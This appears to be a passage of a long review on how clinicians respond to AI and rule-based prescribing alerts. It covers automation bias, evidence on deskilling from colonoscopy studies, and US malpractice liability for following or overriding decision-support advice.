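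Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the exact recommended plan in 26.8 percent of decisions, while those without AI happened to choose it in 8.0 percent. This increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor, which is a sign of automation bias. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

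Partial compliance can therefore be good judgment when the advice is poor. In the Kenyan trial, where most of the advice was sound, reviewers considered most partial compliance unjustified.

Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid, which is closer to a conventional alert. When the list wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1 percent of decisions, compared with 15.5 percent without the list. So physicians do sometimes follow a mistaken warning, at least in an experiment with only six cases and few other warnings.

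### Why do clinicians both ignore and over-follow advice?

One possible explanation is timing. Following a prescribing alert usually means reversing a decision, but in the experiments with drug labels, the advice came before the decision and could shape it.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see an AI's suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis from a photograph of a skin condition. Physicians counted as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written after *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability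 to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order. The measure of deference is also poor, because physicians diagnosed only 11.5 percent of the images correctly without help and each saw only two or three that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI would probably misdiagnose all of those images about three times in four, and would then count as deferential if any of their other diagnoses was right.

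The study also found that physicians often underused the AI. The AI was right on about 79 percent of images, but after seeing its suggestions, physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first only about 33 percent of the time and included it in their top three about 60 percent of the time. Physicians can apparently gain a lot from an AI and still reject much of its correct advice.

Researchers have also tested whether wrong advice is more dangerous when it is persuasive. In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 21.1 percentage points when an LLM explained it and by 14.6 points when the AI gave only its prediction and confidence. Wrong advice barely affected the physicians in any format, but their unaided accuracy was so low that it could hardly fall. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical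 AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation, although the difference from LLM explanations could be due to chance. In the sepsis study, which also varied the format, a direct recommendation led to better decisions than a list of treatments to avoid. For physicians, the evidence that persuasive explanations do harm comes mainly from the citation study, which did not randomise them.

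The system's track record may matter more. Doctors who dismiss alerts because most are irrelevant may, for the same reason, accept nearly everything from a system that is usually right, including its mistakes. Both habits are sensible on average but fail in unusual cases. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Later, the least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

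But a good record doesn't guarantee that clinicians will follow advice. Kenyan officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that gave sound advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on difficult cases by itself, while physicians scored 76 percent when they could consult it and 74 percent when they couldn't. None of these studies randomly varied the system's accuracy to measure its effect on reliance, so the track-record explanation remains largely untested.

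The effort of checking advice could explain more of the pattern. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to verify. This is an association, and Sánchez treats the effect of checking effort on diagnosis as a hypothesis.

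*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI-written drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. An invented statement may stand out to someone who has just treated the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like an ordinary medical phrase until the clinician compares it with the original note. This explanation is an inference, because the trial did not vary the effort of checking. Reviewers found no seriously consequential errors in the final records for physicians.

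The summaries also differ from alerts in what happens if the clinician does nothing. A clinician who signs a draft unchanged accepts its mistakes, while one who continues with an order despite an alert rejects the warning. A busy doctor who takes the quickest route will therefore follow the drafts too often and ignore the alerts, even if they trust both equally. Officers could also follow most of the harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult by doing nothing.

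This difference can't explain everything, because the physicians who used CORA had to change their answers to follow its mistakes. But changing an answer took only a moment, while acting on an alert can mean choosing another drug, ordering a test or phoning a colleague. None of these experiments tested the difference directly by giving clinicians the same wrong advice in two forms, once as a warning they could dismiss and once as an order already filled in.

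## Do clinicians lose skill when a system advises them?

Clinicians may lose skill, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns colonoscopy. In Poland, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after they had begun using it on other patients. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. Hardly anyone has studied whether prescribing alerts have this effect.

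Even so, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to a survey of US health workers cited by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

### Three changes that look alike

Deskilling can happen in more than one way. A doctor may have lost an ability, or may still have it but look less carefully when working alone after getting used to a system that points things out. A trainee who has always had the system may never have acquired the ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls this last problem "never-skilling", a term it credits to Berzin and Topol.

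| Change | What happens to unaided performance | Study that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Falls, and stays low after the system has gone | Test trained clinicians before, during and well after use, alongside others who never had the system |
| Skill never acquired | Rises more slowly than it otherwise would | Randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the system, then test them all without it |
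| Lower vigilance | Falls while the system is in regular use, then recovers quickly | Test clinicians on days without the system, then keep testing after withdrawing it |

A doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining, while one who has stopped looking carefully may only need a reminder that there is no other check. A simple before-and-after comparison can't distinguish lost skill from reduced care. The English trial of the Leeds program couldn't either, because the hospitals never withdrew the program.

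### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

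*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The researchers compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

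| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

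If the AI caused this, lower vigilance is a more likely explanation than lost skill. On average, each endoscopist did about 39 of the 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, plus some of the 400 that the researchers left out. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like that quickly, but they could easily get used to waiting for the screen to mark one. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far when AI was on, though that finding is about working with the AI, not after it.

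The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study also lacked data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope.

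The result with AI adds to this doubt. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent. Instead it was 25.3 percent, slightly below the doctors' rate before they had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Detection was lower in the second period both with and without AI. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, but so would doctors becoming less careful on all days.

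The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at one centre and from 24.7 to 20.2 percent at the other three combined, where the change could be due to chance. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the best centre's rate fell furthest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for all four centres had been unusually high by chance in the first period.

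Most of the missed adenomas were probably less dangerous ones. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

Commentators have often described the study more confidently than its design justifies. Lenharo writes that it shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Omer Ahmad, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics, Budzyń and colleagues noted that automation had weakened pilots' manual skills but described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

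### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched similar patients, which left 2,356 procedures in each group. They used a running total of each group's results to see whether detection was getting better or worse.

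Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the system arrived got better at finding them without AI over the three years. Doctors who had started below 25 percent stayed about the same.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons. If experience alone would have added four points to their detection rate and reliance on AI took away two, the rate without AI would still have risen. To rule out a hidden loss like this, the study would have needed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

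The matching may not have worked perfectly either. According to a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests this happened because AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, so AI seems unlikely to have made experienced doctors miss half of them. Perhaps more high-risk patients ended up in the rooms without AI. If so, the detection rate without AI may overstate the doctors' skill.

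A Norwegian study came closer to the design needed, because the researchers introduced the AI and later withdrew it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

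| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

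This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group.

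A comparison group matters because detection rates change even without AI. In a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, researchers randomly chose which veterans' hospitals received AI detection devices. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that rates fell slightly at the hospitals that did not use them.

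Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the Polish decline was real but temporary. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. If the decline came from reduced vigilance, it should fade once doctors know they no longer have AI.

That can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also went back and forth between rooms with and without AI. Differences in skill don't obviously explain it either, since the best detectors improved in Japan while the best centres fell furthest in Poland. Both studies could still be right about what they measured. Vigilance may drop in the first few months and recover as doctors learn when they have to look for themselves, in which case a three-month study would find a decline and a three-year study would not. Alternatively,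 the extra patients in Poland may have caused most of the fall.

In the October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is a fair count of the studies that found a decline, but the review's section on skill retention does not mention the Japanese or Norwegian study, though both had appeared before Sánchez searched the literature in July and August. Sánchez chose the sources alone and did not aim to include every relevant study.

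### Can trainees learn with the answer on the screen?

The less experienced Norwegian doctors' adjusted detection rate without AI did not rise between the first and last phases, which were 17 months apart on average. The AI might have stopped them from learning. But they may have had little left to learn, since trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies in an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite.

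Other studies suggest that a system's help can teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), learners used a surgical robot to stitch wounds in kidneys outside the body, and some of them could follow an expert's path on the screen. Those learners did better than the others in three test sessions without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a randomised study of 12 trainee radiologists learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer assistance scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

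A randomised trial in software engineering had the opposite result. Lenharo reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was especially clear on questions about finding errors in code.

The kind of help may explain the difference. The stitching guidance showed learners what to do but left them to do it, while the coding assistant could do much of the work for them. If so, an alert that explains why two drugs are dangerous together could teach a junior doctor something, while a system that fills in the right dose would teach much less. Nobody has tested this comparison directly, and all these studies were far shorter than a doctor's training.

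### What happens when alerts fail?

The clearest evidence on rule-based alerts is about vigilance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants doing simulated prescribing tasks missed an error in 49.1 percent of scenarios without alerts, 8.3 percent with correct alerts, and 77.8 percent when the software was running but failed to warn them.

The participants hadn't lost their knowledge, because they did much better when they knew that no software was checking. When they thought software was checking, they stopped looking for errors. An experiment this short can't show how years of alerts affect doctors' memory of dangerous drug combinations. But people working alone missed about half of the errors, so there may not be much skill to lose.

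It is hard to tell from computer outages whether clinicians lose skill over time, because an outage removes the patient's notes, test results and past prescriptions along with the system's advice. When the record system of a London intensive care unit failed, staff moved prescriptions to paper. An abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) lists 26 medication errors and one missing allergy among 47 patients. It gives no error rate for normal days, and staff may have made many of the errors while copying the prescriptions.

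Other outage studies didn't measure prescribing. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites one in which patients affected by an outage had operations that took 10 percent longer and hospital stays afterwards that were 4 percent longer. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found a large increase in workload. Neither result shows whether doctors had lost skill.

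Hospitals also switch off alerts deliberately, but they usually choose the ones that matter least. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors and then removed two types of alert, one that only flagged powerful drugs and one that only flagged prescriptions containing many drugs. Prescribing would probably have stayed the same after their removal even if doctors had come to depend on more useful alerts.

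The best example of a long-term loss from conventional software comes from accounting. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But that system did the work for them, while an alert usually comes after the doctor has chosen a drug. Doctors who override four out of five alerts are still making most of the decisions themselves.

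Alerts may improve unaided work. In the Kenyan study by Korom and colleagues, AI Consult's first check was red less often over time for officers who saw the alerts, but not for officers who didn't. The first check covers what an officer writes before seeing any advice on it, so the officers who saw alerts seem to have learned what triggers a red result. Some may only have learned to write fuller notes, and Penda never tested the officers without the system.

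This evidence is too limited to show whether prescribing alerts cause deskilling. A hospital could test this by hiding one well-established alert from a random half of its doctors and following both groups for several months, with pharmacists ready to catch dangerous orders. If the doctors without the alert made more errors at first and then recovered, the problem would be reduced vigilance. To detect a lasting loss of skill, the hospital would also need a comparison group of doctors who had never had the alert, and few hospitals still have such doctors.

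### The doctor as the check on the system

Skill loss matters more for an advisory-only system than for most tools, because the doctor's own judgment is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) argues that sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, may never become good enough to notice when AI is wrong if they learn to measure only with it. The article also acknowledges a lack of direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

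Suppose an alert system checks 1,000 dangerous orders and misses 100, and doctors notice half of those themselves. Leaving aside alerts that doctors override, 50 dangerous orders get through. If doctors become less vigilant and notice only 30 of the 100, 70 get through, which is 40 percent more with the same software. Override rates would not show this change.

A better system could make up for the loss. If it missed only 50 of the 1,000 orders and doctors noticed 30 percent of those, 35 would get through, fewer than at the start. But doctors see fewer mistakes from a more accurate system, so they get less practice at spotting them.

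### Is it safe to let a skill go?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. The surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without doing so. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that if AI reliably spots growths during colonoscopy, doctors can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this change "skill reallocation".

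This argument is strong if the system is nearly always available. The US veterans' hospitals with AI devices raised their detection rates by 4 percentage points. Suppose AI raises the rate by 4 points when it is working and, as in the most pessimistic reading of the Polish study, lowers it by 6 points when it isn't. Patients would still gain on average if AI was available for more than 60 percent of colonoscopies.

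Hospital computers do much better than that. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an emergency department whose electronic record was down for 58 hours in 20 months, about 0.4 percent of the time. The HELP system in Salt Lake City was down for about 13 hours a year. But doctors can lose access to a tool for other reasons. Zhou's hospital tried an AI detection device for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it. Doctors also move to hospitals that have different systems or none.

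Reliability is the harder condition. During an outage, doctors know they are working without the system and can slow down or ask a colleague. When a working system misses something, they get no such warning, and the prescribing experiment suggests that is when they look least carefully. Chehade's example avoids this problem because surgeons who operate through small cuts exchanged one manual skill for another and still make the decisions themselves. But a doctor who can no longer judge a prescription without the software can't tell when the software is wrong.

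A hospital can therefore safely let doctors lose a skill only if something other than the doctor's review catches the system's errors, such as a second system that makes different mistakes or a specialist who stays in practice. Van de Sande and colleagues would keep the doctor's review as the safeguard by scheduling regular work with the AI switched off and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. Such sessions should help with lost skill, but they may do less for vigilance when the AI is on, because a doctor who knows it is off will probably look carefully.

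## Who is held responsible when advice is ignored or followed?

In the United States, the clinician is usually held responsible for the outcome, whether they followed wrong advice or ignored correct advice. The hospital may share the blame, but the software company seldom does. Much of this is legal reasoning rather than settled law, because courts have hardly ever ruled on cases about alerts.

A lawsuit is only one way to hold someone responsible. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A doctor can win in court and still lose their licence, and a hospital can comply with every regulation even if nobody checks whether its alerts work.

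### What an injured patient has to prove

Suppose the woman on warfarin takes the ketorolac, bleeds badly and sues her doctor. According to *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012), she has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. Expert witnesses tell the court what that conduct is.

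A clinician who receives an alert still makes the decision. Ridgely and Greenberg expected courts to hold a doctor liable for following bad advice, even if the mistake was in the software's database, because a trained physician should have questioned it. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care, points out that a clinician remains accountable after following a wrong recommendation and may also face questions after overriding a warning that proves correct.

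Software companies have a defence that doctors lack. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company meets its duty to patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who then weighs the risks for each patient. Ridgely and Greenberg thought it reasonable to assume that makers of decision support would have similar protection. The argument works only because the software is advisory, and it would be much weaker for pacemaker software, which acts on the patient before anyone can step in.

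Contracts give vendors further protection. Many vendors disclaimed warranties and required hospitals to cover the cost of claims, even when staff had followed the vendor's instructions exactly. In an opinion piece, *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, the psychiatrist Silvertooth (2026) complains that AI companies now assign responsibility to clinicians in agreements that most clinicians click through. Such a contract doesn't stop a patient from suing the vendor, but it can determine who finally pays.

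A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and it also has duties of its own, such as maintaining safe equipment and supervising care. To win a claim that the hospital breached its own duties, a patient must show that it knew or should have known about the flaw. If clinicians override every kidney alert, as they did in one check in Boston, the patient's lawyer could use the alert data to argue that the hospital should have known the alerts weren't working.

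### The override log as evidence

Paper records usually didn't show whether a doctor who overlooked a drug interaction had been warned, but electronic records can show which warning appeared, when, and what the doctor clicked. Ridgely and Greenberg found two Louisiana cases, from 2001 and 2004, in which courts faulted doctors for not considering warnings in a standard drug reference book. They reasoned that a court would be even less forgiving if the warning had been on the doctor's screen.

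The reason a doctor selects for overriding an alert can count against the doctor. If the woman's doctor chose "will monitor as recommended" and never ordered a blood test, the log would show that the doctor knew of a precaution and failed to take it. In the Harvard study of primary care overrides, most patients whose prescribers chose that reason did not get the monitoring.

The log can also help the doctor. A specific note, for instance that the patient has taken both drugs for years with regular blood tests, is good evidence of careful judgment. If nine in ten colleagues override the same alert, the defence can also argue that a reasonably competent doctor would override it. That argument may fail in the minority of US courts that can find a doctor negligent even for following customary practice.

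Most logs contain too little to settle a dispute over responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 medico-legal review, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever the output materially affects care, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. HL7's feedback standard, which has two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", falls well short of that.

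Even a damning log mostly helps a patient prove the breach. In the US, the patient generally also has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Reviewers in the Boston intensive care study were rarely confident that a drug had caused the adverse event, so most of those cases would have been hard to win.

### Why vendors keep warnings that doctors ignore

Fear of lawsuits can also add to the number of alerts. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce "alert fatigue"*, reported that vendors sharply limit changes to their alerts because they fear being sued over a warning they let someone remove.

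To a vendor, keeping a rule about a rare interaction can look safer than deleting it. If the rule produces 100,000 alerts a year across all the vendor's customers, and doctors spend 10 seconds on each, it takes up about 278 hours of doctors' time a year, none of which the vendor pays for. But if the vendor deletes the rule and a patient is then injured, the patient may sue the vendor.

A hospital that wants to delete an alert rule also fears liability. Vendors often discouraged local changes, and their contracts could make the hospital responsible for the consequences. The rule therefore stays, doctors see more alerts and respond to a smaller share of them, and the software records every override. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, called it paradoxical that warnings meant to prevent errors might increase doctors' risk of being sued.

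Vendors' fear of being sued over shorter lists of warnings may be misplaced. Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that shorter or better-targeted lists would not create a high risk of litigation for vendors, hospitals or doctors. Ridgely and Greenberg added that long lists carry legal risks too, since a patient could argue that a system is defective if it gives too many warnings for anyone to use it safely.

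None of these papers measured how many alerts exist because of legal fear. Reviewing thousands of old rules also costs money, which gives vendors a simpler reason to keep them. Legal fear is a plausible explanation for why poor alerts survive, but removing the legal risk might not get rid of them.

### An agreed list, and what became of it

Ridgely and Greenberg's main remedy was a national list of clinically significant drug interactions, agreed on by medical experts. A vendor that used the list could defend leaving out alerts for other interactions, and the list could in time become part of the standard of care. They cited the Netherlands, where all prescribing alerts draw on a single national database and pharmacists share legal responsibility for patients' care.

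| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Professional bodies agree a national list | Researchers produced several short lists |
| The FDA reviews alert software as a high-risk device, which would block state product liability claims | Congress exempted much advisory software from device regulation in 2016 |
| Federal incentive rules endorse the list | The rules required interaction checks but no particular list |
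| Federal certification of record systems requires the list | Certified systems had to let some users adjust alerts, but the rules did not specify which interactions to include |
| Congress protects doctors and hospitals that use the list | No such law followed |

Ridgely and Greenberg themselves had doubts about the last proposal. They found no compelling evidence that a shorter list would put doctors at greater legal risk, so there was little to justify overriding state law. Kesselheim and colleagues also wanted stronger government regulation, together with international guidelines on the most important warnings.

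Researchers have listed and graded drug interactions, which needed no legislation. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* (2016) cites a list of 15 high-severity interactions by Phansalkar and colleagues, another list of the seven most common, and a Swedish and Finnish database that grades interactions from A to D so that hospitals can choose a threshold.

These lists don't seem to have solved the problem. Clinicians still override about four in five interaction alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, still calls alert fatigue the central challenge and notes that single-site studies have shown only that tiered alerts are feasible. A list of 15 interactions also leaves open what to do about the thousands of others. Without legal protection for omitting them, vendors still have the same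 reason to keep them all.

When US regulators wrote the first incentive rules in 2010, several commenters on the draft warned about alert fatigue and asked for checks limited to the most critical drugs. The regulators acknowledged the problem but said solving it was beyond the scope of the rules.

### How many real cases are there?

Ridgely and Greenberg searched databases of US jury verdicts and settlements for drug interaction cases. One national database returned 22 results, and six to eight of them were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They estimated that interactions were involved in substantially fewer than one in 100 malpractice cases.

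Cases about the software were rarer still. A wider search found only two of any relevance, neither about a drug interaction. In one, a computerised testing system treated a dangerously high result as an error and didn't report it, and the patient died. The other concerned an electronic record that nobody could amend, and the doctor won. Among appeal decisions, which set precedents, the closest match was a 2007 case in which a clinic's staff had missed a fatal side effect of HIV treatment, although the warning was in binders at the nursing stations.

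The best-known drug interaction case is that of Libby Zion, who died in a New York hospital in the mid-1980s. A jury found the doctors negligent and cleared the hospital. Nobody appealed, so the decision set no precedent, but the controversy led New York to limit trainee doctors' working hours.

This search is now 14 years old, and it would have missed any private settlements. The small number of cases suggests that vendors and doctors have been reacting to what might happen in court, with very few verdicts to guide them. It doesn't show that overriding an alert is legally safe, because most patients who suffer a medical error never sue, and those who sue win only about a fifth of the time.

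### Is it safest to use AI only to confirm usual care?

Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor is liable when care below the standard injures a patient, and that standard is still based mostly on usual practice.

| AI recommends | Was the AI right? | Doctor's response | Is the doctor liable? |
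|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Yes | Rejects the advice | Yes |
| Usual care | No | Follows the advice | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects the advice | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows the advice | Yes |

The doctor is liable only in the two situations where the patient received unusual care. Whether the AI was right makes no difference.

The legally safer choice for a doctor can be worse for patients. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows the advice, 20 patients do worse than they would have with the usual dose, and they may sue. If the doctor always gives the usual dose, 80 patients do worse than they could have, but none of them has a good claim.

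This incentive should fade as AI becomes part of normal practice, because a reasonably competent doctor would then be expected to use it. Price and colleagues recognised that the standard could change in this way.

Most drug alerts fall in the first row of the table because they recommend the usual, cautious course. Doctors override most of these alerts, which they would seldom do if fear of liability governed their behaviour. The legal risk therefore seems to have influenced the companies that write the rules more than the doctors who see the warnings.

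### What mock jurors think

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of usual or unusual care. In each case, the patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended usual care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how harshly they judged the doctor.

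The result supports half of the argument by Price and colleagues. Using AI to confirm usual care does protect a doctor in the eyes of potential jurors. But those jurors did not punish doctors for following unusual advice in the way the theory predicts, so the pressure to stick to usual care may be weaker than expected.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to an ignored alert, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had also missed it, and in others the AI had flagged it. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology AI, gives the sample as 1,334 US adults and reports these figures:

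| What the AI did | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Having the AI disagree with the radiologist raised the share of jurors who found the radiologist liable by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the size of the effect surprised Bernstein.

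Jurors blamed the radiologist less often when they were told how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, telling jurors that half of the AI's positive flags were false lowered the share who blamed the radiologist from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed too. When both had missed it, telling jurors how often scans the AI called clear did contain a bleed lowered the share from half to a third.

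Most drug alerts are false more often than that, so a doctor who overrode a correct one might have an even better defence. The worse a hospital's alerts are, the easier it is to excuse ignoring them, and a doctor who ignored an alert from a system that is right nine times in ten would have little excuse. The defence also requires someone to have measured the alert's accuracy, which few hospitals do.

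In March 2026, members of the same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, about the order in which a radiologist works. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint with the same design, reports 282 participants. They read about a radiologist who wrongly concluded that a brain scan showed no bleed, although the AI had flagged it as abnormal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group read that the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and the other read that the radiologist looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

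Participants were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had looked once instead of twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This is a relative increase, so if half of the participants sided with the patient after two readings, for example, nearly three quarters would do so after one.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a US trade publication, that reading every scan twice takes longer but should lower liability when the radiologist misses something. The benefit to patients is less clear. In the experiment, the patient suffered the same injury either way. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, the order made little difference to physicians' accuracy. A hospital could adopt the second reading purely for legal protection, and radiologists could then rush through the first one.

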